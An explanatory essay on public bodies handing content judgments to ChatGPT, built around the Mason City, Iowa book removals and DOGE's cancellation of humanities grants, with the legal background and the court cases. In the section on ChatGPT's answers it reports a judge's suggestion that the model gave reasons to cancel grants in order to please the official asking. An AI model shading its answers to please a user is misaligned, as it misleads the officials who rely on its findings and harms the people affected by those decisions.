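# When Public Bodies Let General-Purpose Language Models Judge Content

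## What it means to hand a content judgment to a language model

A content judgment is a finding about what a text or other work says, depicts or is about, on which an official decision depends. Public bodies make these judgments regularly. A school district decides whether a library book depicts a sex act, for example, and a funding agency decides whether a research project falls within its programme. Until recently, someone read the work first, or claimed to have read it. In the last few years, some public bodies have instead asked ChatGPT or another general-purpose language model, which can produce text on any subject but which nobody has built or tested for the particular decision.

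In the spring of 2025, Justin Fox was reviewing grants made by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds humanities research. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President. One grant supported "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. Fox gave ChatGPT the project's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The reply opened with "Yes", continued with one sentence about the industry's influence on municipal officials, and ended with the tag "#DEI". Fox put answers like this one into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to pick grants for cancellation. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*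 (McMahon, 2026), the federal ruling that later held the cancellations unlawful, quotes the reply in full. The middle sentence of the reply is a fair summary of the project, but it doesn't concern diversity, equity or inclusion, and only the hashtag connects it to the "Yes".

### What counts as a content judgment

Much official work requires no judgment of content. The NEH's statute includes both kinds of question. It lets the agency's chairperson, under certain conditions, act alone on applications for $30,000 or less, and it authorises support for programmes of "substantial scholarly and cultural significance". A clerk or a spreadsheet can check an application against the $30,000 limit by comparing two numbers, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the comparison. Judging significance takes someone who has read the proposal and has a view of what significance is.

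Some rules seem to need only arithmetic but contain a word that needs interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions the US tax authority's online assistant, which treats whether an expense was "necessary" as a simple yes-or-no fact. A taxpayer may rely on the result and find out later that the courts disagree.

Drafting help is different again, because an official who reads the file and reaches a decision before asking a chatbot to tidy the letter has handed over only the wording. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, draws a similar line. It lists summarising documents and composing memoranda as potentially useful tasks, advises against using chatbots for legal analysis, and states that judges must always read the underlying documents.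 That last instruction matters because an official who reads only the summary is using it as the finding.

### How a model produces a yes or a no

The process starts with the prompt, which is the instruction together with whatever material the official supplies. Software cuts this text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, write the final step as

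P(next token = tᵢ | text so far) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is a long list of numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, and wᵢ is an equally long list of weights, fixed in training, for the token tᵢ. The better the two lists match, the more likely the token is. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

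Fox's prompt required the reply to begin with "Yes." or "No.", so the verdict hung on a single token. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.45. An official who gets "Yes" sees exactly what they would have seen at 0.99. The figure itself would not help much either. As Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, stress, it measures how likely the model is to generate the word, which is a different thing from how likely the word is to be right. The short explanation comes afterwards, as the continuation of a text that already contains the "Yes". (Many newer models generate a stretch of working before the visible reply, and for those the order is less simple.)

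A language model may give different answers to the same question. Chatbots normally draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a 45 per cent chance comes up fairly often. Developers can make the system always take the likeliest token by setting the "temperature" to zero, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts that number, for example, the 0.1 is lost. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions, so other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities. Such a small change should flip the verdict only where "Yes" and "No" were nearly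 level, but those are the borderline cases, where one would most like a stable answer. Suppliers may also change a model without telling anyone, as Fang and colleagues warn, so an objector who repeats the question a year later may be asking a different model.

A model's judgment also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote twenty prompts with the same meaning, each telling a model to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. With GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, the share of correct labels ranged from 55 per cent with the worst wording to 81 per cent with the best. Purushothama and colleagues put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine phrasings each, and in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers across the nine phrasings. That figure overstates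 the inconsistency, because one stray answer is enough to count, and one phrasing asks whether the model disagrees that somebody is not covered, a double negative that Purushothama and colleagues call complex even for humans. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine phrasings for 68 of the 138 disputes. These models are now old and most are small, so the results are not a reliable guide to how consistent current models are.

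A model's answer also depends on what text it is given. If a librarian types only a title and an author, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which may be reviews, study guides and quotations for a famous novel and almost nothing for an obscure one. The reply reads just as fluently in both cases. The guidance for judges says that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination of words is "not necessarily the most accurate answer". A chatbot with web search may fetch pages about the book, but those are not the book itself. Supplying the work itself solves this problem. Fox supplied spreadsheet descriptions instead of the grant applications, so ChatGPT's answers were about a few lines of summary. His colleague Nate Cavanaugh testified that the two of them had not read the applications either.

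Finally, if the prompt doesn't define the criterion, the model's training has to supply its meaning too. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. The people working with the spreadsheet did not share a definition either. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), filed by the scholarly associations and authors who sued, Fox counted any grant about a specific minority group as DEI. Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, associated the term with advancing a particular social or political point of view, and rejected several of ChatGPT's answers when lawyers showed them to him.

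Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model's answer relies on one of them with no sign that there was a choice. They distinguish ambiguous terms, which have separate meanings ("harmful" to the body, or to a reputation), from vague ones, which have a single meaning with an unclear boundary ("tall"). Their example of vagueness is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to look for library books containing "sex acts". The Bible has passages that allude to such acts. A thoughtful reader would probably say that the answer depends on what counts as a sex act, but a "Yes" or "No" leaves that out. Officials also collapse ambiguity whenever they write a definition into a memo, but a memo has an author, and people can quote and criticize it.

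### Keyword searches and trained classifiers

Before he turned to ChatGPT, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words on a list he labelled "Detection Codes", among them "tribal", "melting pot", "equality" and "gay". A keyword search is crude, because it catches a word in every sense and misses the same idea in other words, but it is completely open to inspection. The same list run on the same text always gives the same hits, and a grantee can see which word triggered the flag. The list's slant is visible too, and the American Council of Learned Societies points out that it had no entry for "white" or "heterosexual". A bare prompt involves choices of the same sort, but they are encoded in the model's billions of weights, where nobody can read them. A prompt can also flag text that contains none of the listed words. None of Fox's words appears in the passages McMahon quotes from the plastics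 description, so a keyword search would probably not have flagged that grant.

A classifier trained for one task is the opposite case. Lawyers have used one kind for years, called technology-assisted review, which the guidance for judges describes. Lawyers mark a set of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the system learns from their markings, then looks for similar documents in a collection too large to read. The criterion comes from people who know the case and can defend their choices. They can also hold back some marked documents from training and measure how often the system agrees with them.

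An agency can treat a general-purpose model in the same way, and Fang and colleagues explain how. The user writes a codebook that defines the criterion and gives examples, has experts label a sample by hand, keeps that sample out of the prompt, and decides in advance how much agreement would be good enough. In their example, on whether students set themselves specific goals, the codebook has three levels with a sample answer for each, and agreement among four expert annotators exceeded 0.85 in a pilot. They see no reason to expect a model to settle questions on which human experts agree much less than that. So whether anyone defined the question and checked the answers before using them matters more than whether the tool is a classifier or a chatbot.

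### A scale of reliance

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence in their 2025 inventory and designated 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). That count doesn't measure how much anyone relies on the output. For content judgments, it helps to separate five degrees of reliance.

| Degree | What the model's answer does | What is left for the official |
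|---|---|---|
| Finding material | Points to passages or documents | Reads them and makes the finding |
| Screening | Settles which items get a human look | Examines the flagged items only |
| Recommending | Proposes a finding | Can check it against the work and reject it |
| Deciding in fact | Settles the outcome, because nobody checks it | Signs |
| Deciding in law | Is the decision, because a legal rule gives it that effect | Nothing in the individual case |

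Screening deserves more suspicion than its name suggests, because the official can reject items the model flagged wrongly but never sees the ones it missed. Whatever the procedure manual says, whether the model is recommending or deciding depends on what people do with its answer. An official who has two days to review 1,000 rows, with no access to the underlying works, is poorly placed to reject anything. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, would limit agencies to uses in which accountable officials can meaningfully review the output, and suggests literature reviews, criticism of draft rules and help with drafting.

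The NEH case is hard to place on this scale. Ascher writes that DOGE "rubber-stamped" ChatGPT's answers and used them as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants, which would mean that ChatGPT in fact made the decisions. But the American Council of Learned Societies records that Fox and Cavanaugh also went through about 400 grants that neither ChatGPT nor NEH staff had flagged, and presumed them wasteful unless they suited the new administration. A "Yes" from ChatGPT was a ground for cancelling a grant, but only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so a "No" gave very little protection.

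### What people lose, and which people

When a work is removed from a library or a course, most of the readers and students who lose access to it will never know it was there, and the author may not hear of the removal either. No single person loses much, which is one reason such decisions can pass without objection.

Funding decisions affect people who have already made plans. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 NEH grant for a book on the antiquities trade and says the agency required her to take a year's leave to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before the leave began. Lee Jasperse, at the University of Chicago, lost an entire fellowship at another institution because it depended on $30,000 of NEH money.

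In eligibility decisions, a person applies for a benefit, a permit or a legal status, and a wrong finding about their documents can deprive them of an income or a right. They at least know that they applied and were refused.

Classifying a grant has no effect on it until somebody acts on the label. Before DOGE arrived, NEH staff had rated grants "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for their connection with DEI and related subjects, and that exercise ended no grants. The staff then passed the spreadsheet to Fox and Cavanaugh, who used it as their starting point.

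### The law in outline

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and lawyers call an act beyond those powers *ultra vires*. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to a chairperson, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. For most applications, it requires the chairperson to wait for a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens.

People harmed by a public body's decision can often ask a court to examine it, which is called judicial review. The judge asks whether the body had the power to act, followed the required procedure, respected constitutional rights and can give a sensible account of what it did, but does not normally make the decision again. Caputo observes that when American courts reach the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it was plausible, not whether it was correct. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of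 1946, the main US statute on judicial review, a court works from the material that the decision-makers considered.

Such review depends on a record, so the law requires many public bodies to keep one and to give reasons for their decisions. McMahon quotes the American rule that an agency must examine the relevant data and give "a satisfactory explanation for its action". Caputo traces the arrangement back to 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. Judges and legislators lacked the commission's expertise and could not easily tell whether it was doing its job. Records, stated reasons and disclosure let them check an agency's work without redoing it. How detailed the reasons must be depends on the country and the kind of decision, and some decisions require none.

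## Removing books, courses and teaching material

In the summer of 2023, the school district of Mason City, Iowa, took 19 books out of its libraries after ChatGPT answered "yes" to a question about each of them. Deborah Caldwell-Stone, who directs the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, said no district had relied on AI for this before, according to Pendharkar's *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (2023). The case is small, and the district soon put three of the books back. But its administrators explained their process to reporters at some length, so we can follow it from the law to the removal of the books.

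### The law and the deadline

The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 496*, an education statute that Governor Kim Reynolds signed on 26 May 2023, requires school libraries to hold "age-appropriate" materials. It defines that phrase broadly, as topics, messages and teaching methods that suit the typical capacities of an age group. But it also excludes "any material with descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", regardless of the book's literary merit or the student's age. Another section of the Iowa Code lists the six kinds of act that count.

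According to Little Village's *Legal challenge to Iowa's school book ban enters a new phase*, the ban exempts approved texts for science and health classes, and Republican legislators added an exemption for the Bible and other religious texts after hearing that the Bible might otherwise have to be removed. The Bible was therefore never at risk in Mason City.

A first violation brings a written warning. If the state finds that a superintendent or employee knowingly broke the law, that person can face a hearing before the Board of Educational Examiners and disciplinary action. The library rules took effect on 1 July 2023, and the penalties were due to start on 1 January 2024. Districts asked the state education department how to comply. On 28 July the department published a summary of the new laws, but the summary gave no practical advice. The department told Education Week, Pendharkar's paper,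 that each district had to write its own policies.

### From a master list to 19 removals

Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent for curriculum and a former English teacher, ran the review. Schmidt (2023), in *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries*, printed the district's own account of it. Staff combined several published lists of commonly challenged books into a master list, then kept only the books that people had challenged over sexual content. Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) adds that they asked only about titles the district owned. That left about 50, by Pendharkar's count. (Hlas (2023), in *"Friday Night Lights" no longer banned in Mason City schools*, speaks of more than 100 books in question, which may be the list at an earlier stage.)

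Exman entered the titles into ChatGPT and asked whether each book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". If the answer was yes, the district removed the book from its libraries for grades 7 to 12 and stored it in the administrative building while waiting for guidance from the state. The 19 books included Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner* and Buzz Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*. The district also planned to have teachers go through the books in their classrooms, and some teachers had asked for a list of titles to look for.

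Exman told Popular Science that the question used "the specific language of the law". That is roughly true of the phrase itself, but its legal meaning comes from the list of six acts, which the question as she reported it did not include. ChatGPT had to answer without a definition of a sex act or a standard for how much detail turns a mention into a description.

She considered this the easier half of the job. "Age-appropriate" was "pretty subjective", she said, while the sex-act test was "more objective". Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used AI to Help Remove Library Books* reports that the district left the judgments about age to its staff. That division is reasonable, since whether a book contains a certain kind of passage is closer to a question of fact, but answering it still requires someone to check the book.

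### A question about books the model did not have

The main defect of the exercise was that the district gave ChatGPT only the books' titles, not their texts. Experienced users of these systems saw this immediately. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *An Iowa school district is using ChatGPT* that OpenAI does not disclose its models' training data. Nobody in Mason City could know whether ChatGPT had processed the full text of *Sold* or *Monday's Not Coming*, or only what other people had written about them.

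Every book on the list was there because someone had complained about its sexual content, and such complaints end up in news stories, on school board agendas and on campaign websites. When ChatGPT answered "yes", it may have been drawing on that writing and repeating the original complaint. Nobody can check this now, but because it is possible, the challenge list and ChatGPT's answers shouldn't be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

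With only a "yes", the official also doesn't know which passages to check. If the district had given the model the text of each book and asked for the relevant passages, a librarian could have turned to the page and agreed or disagreed within a minute or two.

Bissinger, whose book follows a Texas high school football team, insisted that it depicts no sexual acts at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to ban* (2023) reports that when the newspaper's reporter asked ChatGPT whether the book depicts or describes a sexual act, it answered "No" and added a few lines about football culture and the town of Odessa. Bissinger asked too and also got a no. The district's screenshots, which the newspaper reviewed, showed a "yes" to the same question.

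Popular Science named all 19 books together and asked ChatGPT whether any contained "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT put four in that category. It described six as having mature themes but not necessarily explicit content, and the other nine as having little or none. It first reported that *The Kite Runner* had little to no explicit sexual content, but in a separate reply reported that the book contained a description of a sexual assault. *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why* (Hagy, 2023) reports that Insider, a news site, asked ChatGPT the district's question three times and got contradictory answers.

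The Popular Science result is less damning than it sounds, because "explicit" is a stricter standard than the statute's and the question covered 19 books in a single prompt. The Inquirer's comparison is closer to like for like. When two answers conflict, one must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Exman reread *Friday Night Lights* and found that the "yes" was wrong.

### Who checked, and what went back

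Exman checked ChatGPT's answers against what she remembered of books she had read or taught. She showed the final list of 19 books to the district's teacher librarian, who was not surprised by any of them. Superintendent Pat Hamilton compared the list with BookLooks, a website where parents review books for objectionable content.

Staff found mistakes when they checked the books more closely. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iowa schools will reverse 'Friday Night Lights' ban after backlash* (2023), Exman explained that they had looked for specific offending passages in each of the 19 books. For 13, they relied on sources such as BookLooks and Common Sense Media, a site that reviews media for parents. They read the other six themselves, some in full and some only in the chapters that detailed summaries pointed to. Three books then went back into the catalogue: *Friday Night Lights*, Sherman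 Alexie's *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian* and Lois Duncan's *Killing Mr. Griffin*.

Sixteen books stayed out, the 13 from the websites and three others. The three reinstated books were therefore presumably all among the six that somebody opened, so half of those six did not belong on the list. That error rate doesn't necessarily apply to the other 13, because a quoted passage is decent evidence under a law that ignores context, and the websites apparently had passages to quote. In that case, the passages justified the removals, and they did not come from ChatGPT. Staff could have looked up all 50 titles on the same websites without using the chatbot.

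By one count, 16 of ChatGPT's 19 "yes" answers were right, a precision of 84 per cent, but that figure overstates how well it could tell the books apart. The district had already narrowed the list to books with a reputation for sexual content, so a tool that answered "yes" to every title might have scored about as well. The district did not report checking the 30 or so books that got a "no", so it is unknown how many of those the law covered.

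### Was there really no time to read?

The district's defence was that it was "simply not feasible to read every book". That was true of the whole collection, which included texts that schools had bought, received as gifts or found. But the district used lists of challenged books to narrow the collection, and ChatGPT was used on only about 50 titles. Staff had settled the six doubtful ones by late August, within about a fortnight of the first newspaper report. The penalties were still four months away, and Hamilton said that administrators knew this when they decided to act before the school year began.

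The stronger part of the defence is that the law was already in force, teachers risked discipline over books on their own shelves, and the state had given districts no useful guidance. Exman didn't want to remove any books. She told USA Today, in a remark Hlas quotes, "I saw an odious path, and I tried to take a less-horrible one", and she described her aim as a good faith effort "with minimal time and energy".

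Caldwell-Stone thought the district should have used its existing procedure. Under that procedure, a person who objects to a book fills in a form, the superintendent convenes a committee within two weeks, and the committee makes a recommendation within five school days of meeting. The district had found no formal challenge from a parent in 20 years. Hamilton replied that a committee might well vote to keep a book and the district would still be breaking the law. He was right that the committee could no longer keep a book because of its value, but it could still have answered the narrower question of whether the book describes a sex act.

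PEN America, which campaigns for writers' freedom of expression, called the use of ChatGPT "deeply misguided". Liz Woolery, its digital policy lead, argued that such tools can miss "the nuances of context and intent" and would speed up censorship. Her point about nuance applies to much content review but not well to this case, because the Iowa test leaves hardly any room for context or intent. A careful human applying it would probably have removed *Beloved* too. The Intercept (2023) described the problem better, calling the episode another use of technology to give "a gloss of neutrality" to a political act.

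A vague law with penalties seems to have been enough to make Iowa schools remove books quickly, with or without a chatbot. PEN America's *Nearly 3,400 Books Were Banned in Iowa* (2023) cites a Des Moines Register survey that found 3,385 books pulled across the state that autumn, including *Captain Underpants* and the Holocaust memoir *Maus*. PEN America had counted six bans in Iowa in the previous school year. The survey figure doesn't show how many districts used a chatbot, but Mason City's 19 books are a tiny part of the total.

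Removals picked up again in 2026, after an appeals court let the state enforce the law. Jensen's hostile but detailed *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books* (2026) reports that the suburban district of Johnston removed over 210 titles, that at least nine districts removed George Orwell's *1984*, and that books banned in one district remain on the shelves in the next. Jensen guesses that AI is "likely" in use again. She imagines an official giving it the state's definition of a sex act and the library catalogue, then asking for matches. That would supply the definition that Mason City left out, but it would repeat the city's other mistake, because a catalogue doesn't contain the text of the books.

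### The Iowa law in court

The litigation over Senate File 496 concerns the law itself, not anyone's use of ChatGPT, but it determines what an author or student can object to after a book is removed.

Two groups of plaintiffs, one led by the publisher Penguin Random House, sued in November 2023. At the end of December, a federal judge, Stephen Locher, issued a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while a case proceeds. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa, lifted the injunction in August 2024 and told him to apply a test from a newer Supreme Court decision. He did so, found several dozen unconstitutional applications of the book provision, and blocked it again in March 2025.

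On 6 April 2026 the Eighth Circuit lifted that injunction too. Erickson (2026), writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win. In May the court refused to rehear the case, and Iowa can now enforce the law.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces most of the panel's reasoning. The panel treated a school library as part of the curriculum, so it applied the test from *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Under that test, a school may control speech that appears to carry its approval if its actions are "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns". The panel held that keeping sexual content away from pupils is such a concern. It also reasoned that students do not lose their right to receive information, because they can get the books elsewhere.

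The panel also rejected the complaint that the law was too vague. It reasoned that educators need not "import their view or understanding" of a sex act because the Iowa Code defines the term. This assumes that whoever applies the law uses that definition. Mason City's prompt did not include it, so the district relied on the model's interpretation of the term.

The plaintiffs have since narrowed their case. Their earlier "facial" challenge attacked the library provision as a whole. Penguin Random House's *Third Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 27 July, instead challenges the removal of nine books by the Urbandale, East Union and Nevada districts. Mason City is not a defendant, but two of the nine, Jodi Picoult's *Nineteen Minutes* and Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*, were also on its list. The complaint alleges that the state told districts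 to err on the side of removal.

The publishers lost in the Eighth Circuit but see some help in the ruling. According to the publishers, quoted in Little Village, the court read the law as covering only "reasonably detailed descriptions of specific sex acts", so districts should never have pulled many of the books they did. If the publishers are right, Mason City's question was too broad as well as undefined. ChatGPT might correctly answer "yes" for a novel that mentions in passing that two characters slept together, even though the law would allow the book.

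### Is a library's collection government speech?

The disagreement over whether the Constitution limits library removals at all is older than the Iowa case. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), all the Supreme Court justices accepted that a school may remove books that are "pervasively vulgar" or unsuitable for the age group. They split four to four on whether it may remove books because of their viewpoint, an issue that also arises with the cancelled humanities grants. The ninth, Justice White, saw no need to decide. The Eighth Circuit now gives *Pico* no weight on the First Amendment question.

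In *Little v. Llano County*, patrons of a Texas public library sued over the removal of 17 books, which they said officials had taken away because of how the books treated race and sex. In May 2025 the Fifth Circuit dismissed their free speech claims by ten votes to seven. All ten judges in the majority agreed that the right to receive information does not oblige a library to keep a particular book. Only seven joined the lead opinion by Duncan (2025) in full, including the part holding that a library's collection is government speech (*Little v. Llano County*, 2025). The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) concluded that this part is not binding precedent, although later summaries often attribute it to the whole majority.

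The argument starts from the rule that the Free Speech Clause restrains a government when it regulates others' speech, but not when it speaks for itself. A county that picks some books and leaves out others is expressing a view about what is worth reading, as an anthology's editor does. On this view, a patron who dislikes the selection can complain to the county or vote against its officials, but has no free speech claim.

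The obvious objection to the government speech argument is that libraries stock books that contradict each other. A library that owns both *The Communist Manifesto* and *The Road to Serfdom* is not advocating both, and few readers would think it was. A defender can answer that the selection conveys only that these books are worth having. But then a county could remove every book that favours one political party and call the result its message. The dissenting judges, as 600 Camp's *Book 'Em* (2025) summarises them, held that the First Amendment protects the public's access to information and ideas in public libraries. The Eighth Circuit rejected Iowa's version of the government speech argument in 2024, as Publishers Weekly's *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision in Iowa Book Banning Case* (2024) reported, and its 2026 ruling rests on *Hazelwood* instead. EveryLibrary's *Rejecting Government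 Speech Doctrine in Public Libraries in Little v. Llano County* points out that the Fifth Circuit expressly left open challenges under other parts of the Constitution, so other challenges may be possible even there.

The choice between these theories matters when a chatbot has flagged a book by mistake. If the collection is government speech, the Free Speech Clause gives the author no claim, even if the chatbot's "yes" was wrong. Under *Hazelwood*, the removal still needs a valid educational purpose, and an author in Bissinger's position could at least argue that protecting teenagers from a sex scene that isn't in the book doesn't qualify.

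## The humanities grants cancelled after a ChatGPT review

Between 1 and 3 April 2025, DOGE sent notices ending more than 1,400 NEH grants. The NEH had hardly ever cancelled a grant before. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, in which the grantees had broken the terms of their grants. The scholars and associations who sued obtained spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony, so this case is much better documented than the Iowa book removals.

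### Executive orders and staff ratings

Mason City was applying a statute, but the NEH was responding to executive orders, which are the President's instructions to the executive branch. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for DEI and "environmental justice" as far as the law allowed. They also had to list the grantees who had received such money since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president. The order did not define DEI. In another order that day, Trump told agencies to stop funding "gender ideology". In a third, on 26 February, he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with DOGE and to cancel or change them where appropriate.

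On 7 February Brett Bobley, the NEH's chief information officer, told staff to review every grant since the start of the Biden administration and rate its connection with these subjects. Staff did the rating themselves, and their notes were much like what ChatGPT later produced. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), they rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land. They rated a book by Nicole Jenkins, a Howard University professor, "medium" because it discussed white supremacy and discrimination against Black women. Where they saw no risk of promoting any of the listed subjects, they wrote "N/A".

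Fox and Cavanaugh first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. By then Fox had run his keyword list against the grant descriptions on a public government website. He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective. His "Craziest Grants" included a virtual-reality visit to Mesa Verde National Park, guided by the voices of Native American communities. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the grant money was still unspent, and Cavanaugh wrote that it could "presumably be clawed back". Wolfson sent Fox and Cavanaugh the staff ratings the next day.

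### The prompt

Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in the 1,162 grants that the agency's own staff had marked "N/A", meaning they had found none. He testified that the aim was to find more grants to put "on the road to termination".

Fox used the same prompt for every description: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..." McMahon leaves the last sentence out of her opinion.

The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection to DEI was enough. Most work in the humanities is about some group of people, and a determined reader can connect almost any of it to diversity. The limit of 120 characters, about twenty words, left no room to explain that the answer depended on the meaning of DEI. The instruction on style suggests that Fox wanted text he could paste straight into a spreadsheet, and he did paste the replies into one. ChatGPT didn't follow its instructions reliably. Its reply about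 the plastics history contains the words "This description" and runs to about 175 characters.

The descriptions were typically a few sentences long. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left. They did not open project websites or any other material. When a lawyer asked whether the description was exhaustive, Cavanaugh called it "thorough".

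### What ChatGPT answered

*My Underground Mother* is a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the film dealt with gender-based violence and "overlooked histories" and amplified "marginalized voices". Fox testified that he agreed with that answer. Nobody had specified which meaning of DEI applied, so there was no standard for judging the answer. It is right if DEI means any attention to groups that others have mistreated or ignored, but wrong if DEI means hiring preferences and diversity training.

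The Whaling Museum & Education Center wanted to build a display around a full-size whale skeleton, which it described as a "visitor-responsive, inclusive, inquiry-based" experience. Because of the word "inclusive", ChatGPT concluded that the project was "aligned with DEI principles". McMahon commented that perhaps the whales were the marginalised group. The museum probably meant that all sorts of visitors should be able to enjoy the exhibit. The "Yes" is just about defensible, since the question was whether the project related to DEI "at all". But a keyword search for "inclusive" would have given the same result, and a language model is supposed to take account of how a word is used.

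The Roman laws project would have produced a free scholarly edition of all surviving inscribed legislation from classical Rome. Not even a single word could account for ChatGPT's "Yes" in this case. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". As with the plastics history, the explanation summarizes the project fairly but does not support the verdict.

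ChatGPT gave a "Yes" to a grant to restore the oldest building in Albany, New York, for celebrating the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. This answer is awkward for both the government and the plaintiffs. The American Council of Learned Societies told the court that ChatGPT never classified a grant as DEI because it involved a white or other majority group, and the Albany answer looks like an exception. The general pattern is still clear. McMahon found hundreds of answers in which the only reason for the "Yes" was a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

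For example, ChatGPT gave opposite answers for two grants about veterans. One would have funded discussions of Chinese Americans' service in the Second World War and later conflicts. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the project recognised the contributions of Chinese American veterans. The other was for reading war literature with veterans and serving military personnel and, in separate forums, with residents of West Texas. ChatGPT answered "No", explaining that the project "focuses on veterans".

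We can't tell from these examples how often ChatGPT gave absurd answers, because the plaintiffs and the judge chose them to make a point. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the opinion cites no test of it, and some of the answers were "No". The phrase "at all" and the missing definition could instead explain many of the strange results, although they hardly explain the Roman laws.

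### From the combined list to the notices

Fox then merged the two sets of judgments. He marked "Yes" for every grant that NEH staff had flagged and noted under "DEI Rationale" that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. For the grants that ChatGPT had flagged, he pasted in its explanation word for word. ACLS, in its index of the court exhibits, dates the email with this list to 17 March, so Fox finished it within four days of receiving the staff ratings.

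The combined list had 1,057 grants marked as DEI. This number includes the grants that staff had flagged, so dividing it by the 1,162 descriptions would not give the rate at which ChatGPT flagged grants. It is easy to mistake for the number of times ChatGPT answered "Yes", because McMahon gives it just after a run of ChatGPT's odder answers.

Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh of DOGE made clear they wanted to end grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, as well as those related to DEI. They went on to the roughly 400 grants that nobody had flagged. One late addition was a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall, a Catholic university. McDonald testified that it had nothing to do with DEI and was not wasteful.

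NEH leaders could suggest grants to save from cancellation, but only if the grants were unrelated to DEI and either concerned the American Revolution or would look bad to cancel. The grants that were kept were largely for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. After the cancellations, Wolfson texted McDonald that DOGE had cut grants "having nothing to do with DEI", and McDonald replied with a thumbs-up.

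| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Grants that staff had marked "N/A" and Fox put to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants marked as DEI on the combined list, by staff or by ChatGPT, and cancelled on that ground |
| About 400 | Other Biden-era grants, flagged by neither, that DOGE also reviewed |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists "to cancel" |
| More than 1,400 | Grants that DOGE cancelled |
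| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared |

Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April, in nearly identical words and under McDonald's name. The next day he reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had arrived. McMahon puts the value of the cancelled grants at over $100 million, while DOGE claimed on social media to have saved $163 million.

### Viewpoint discrimination

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. She held that DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end, and that the cancellations violated the Constitution in two ways.

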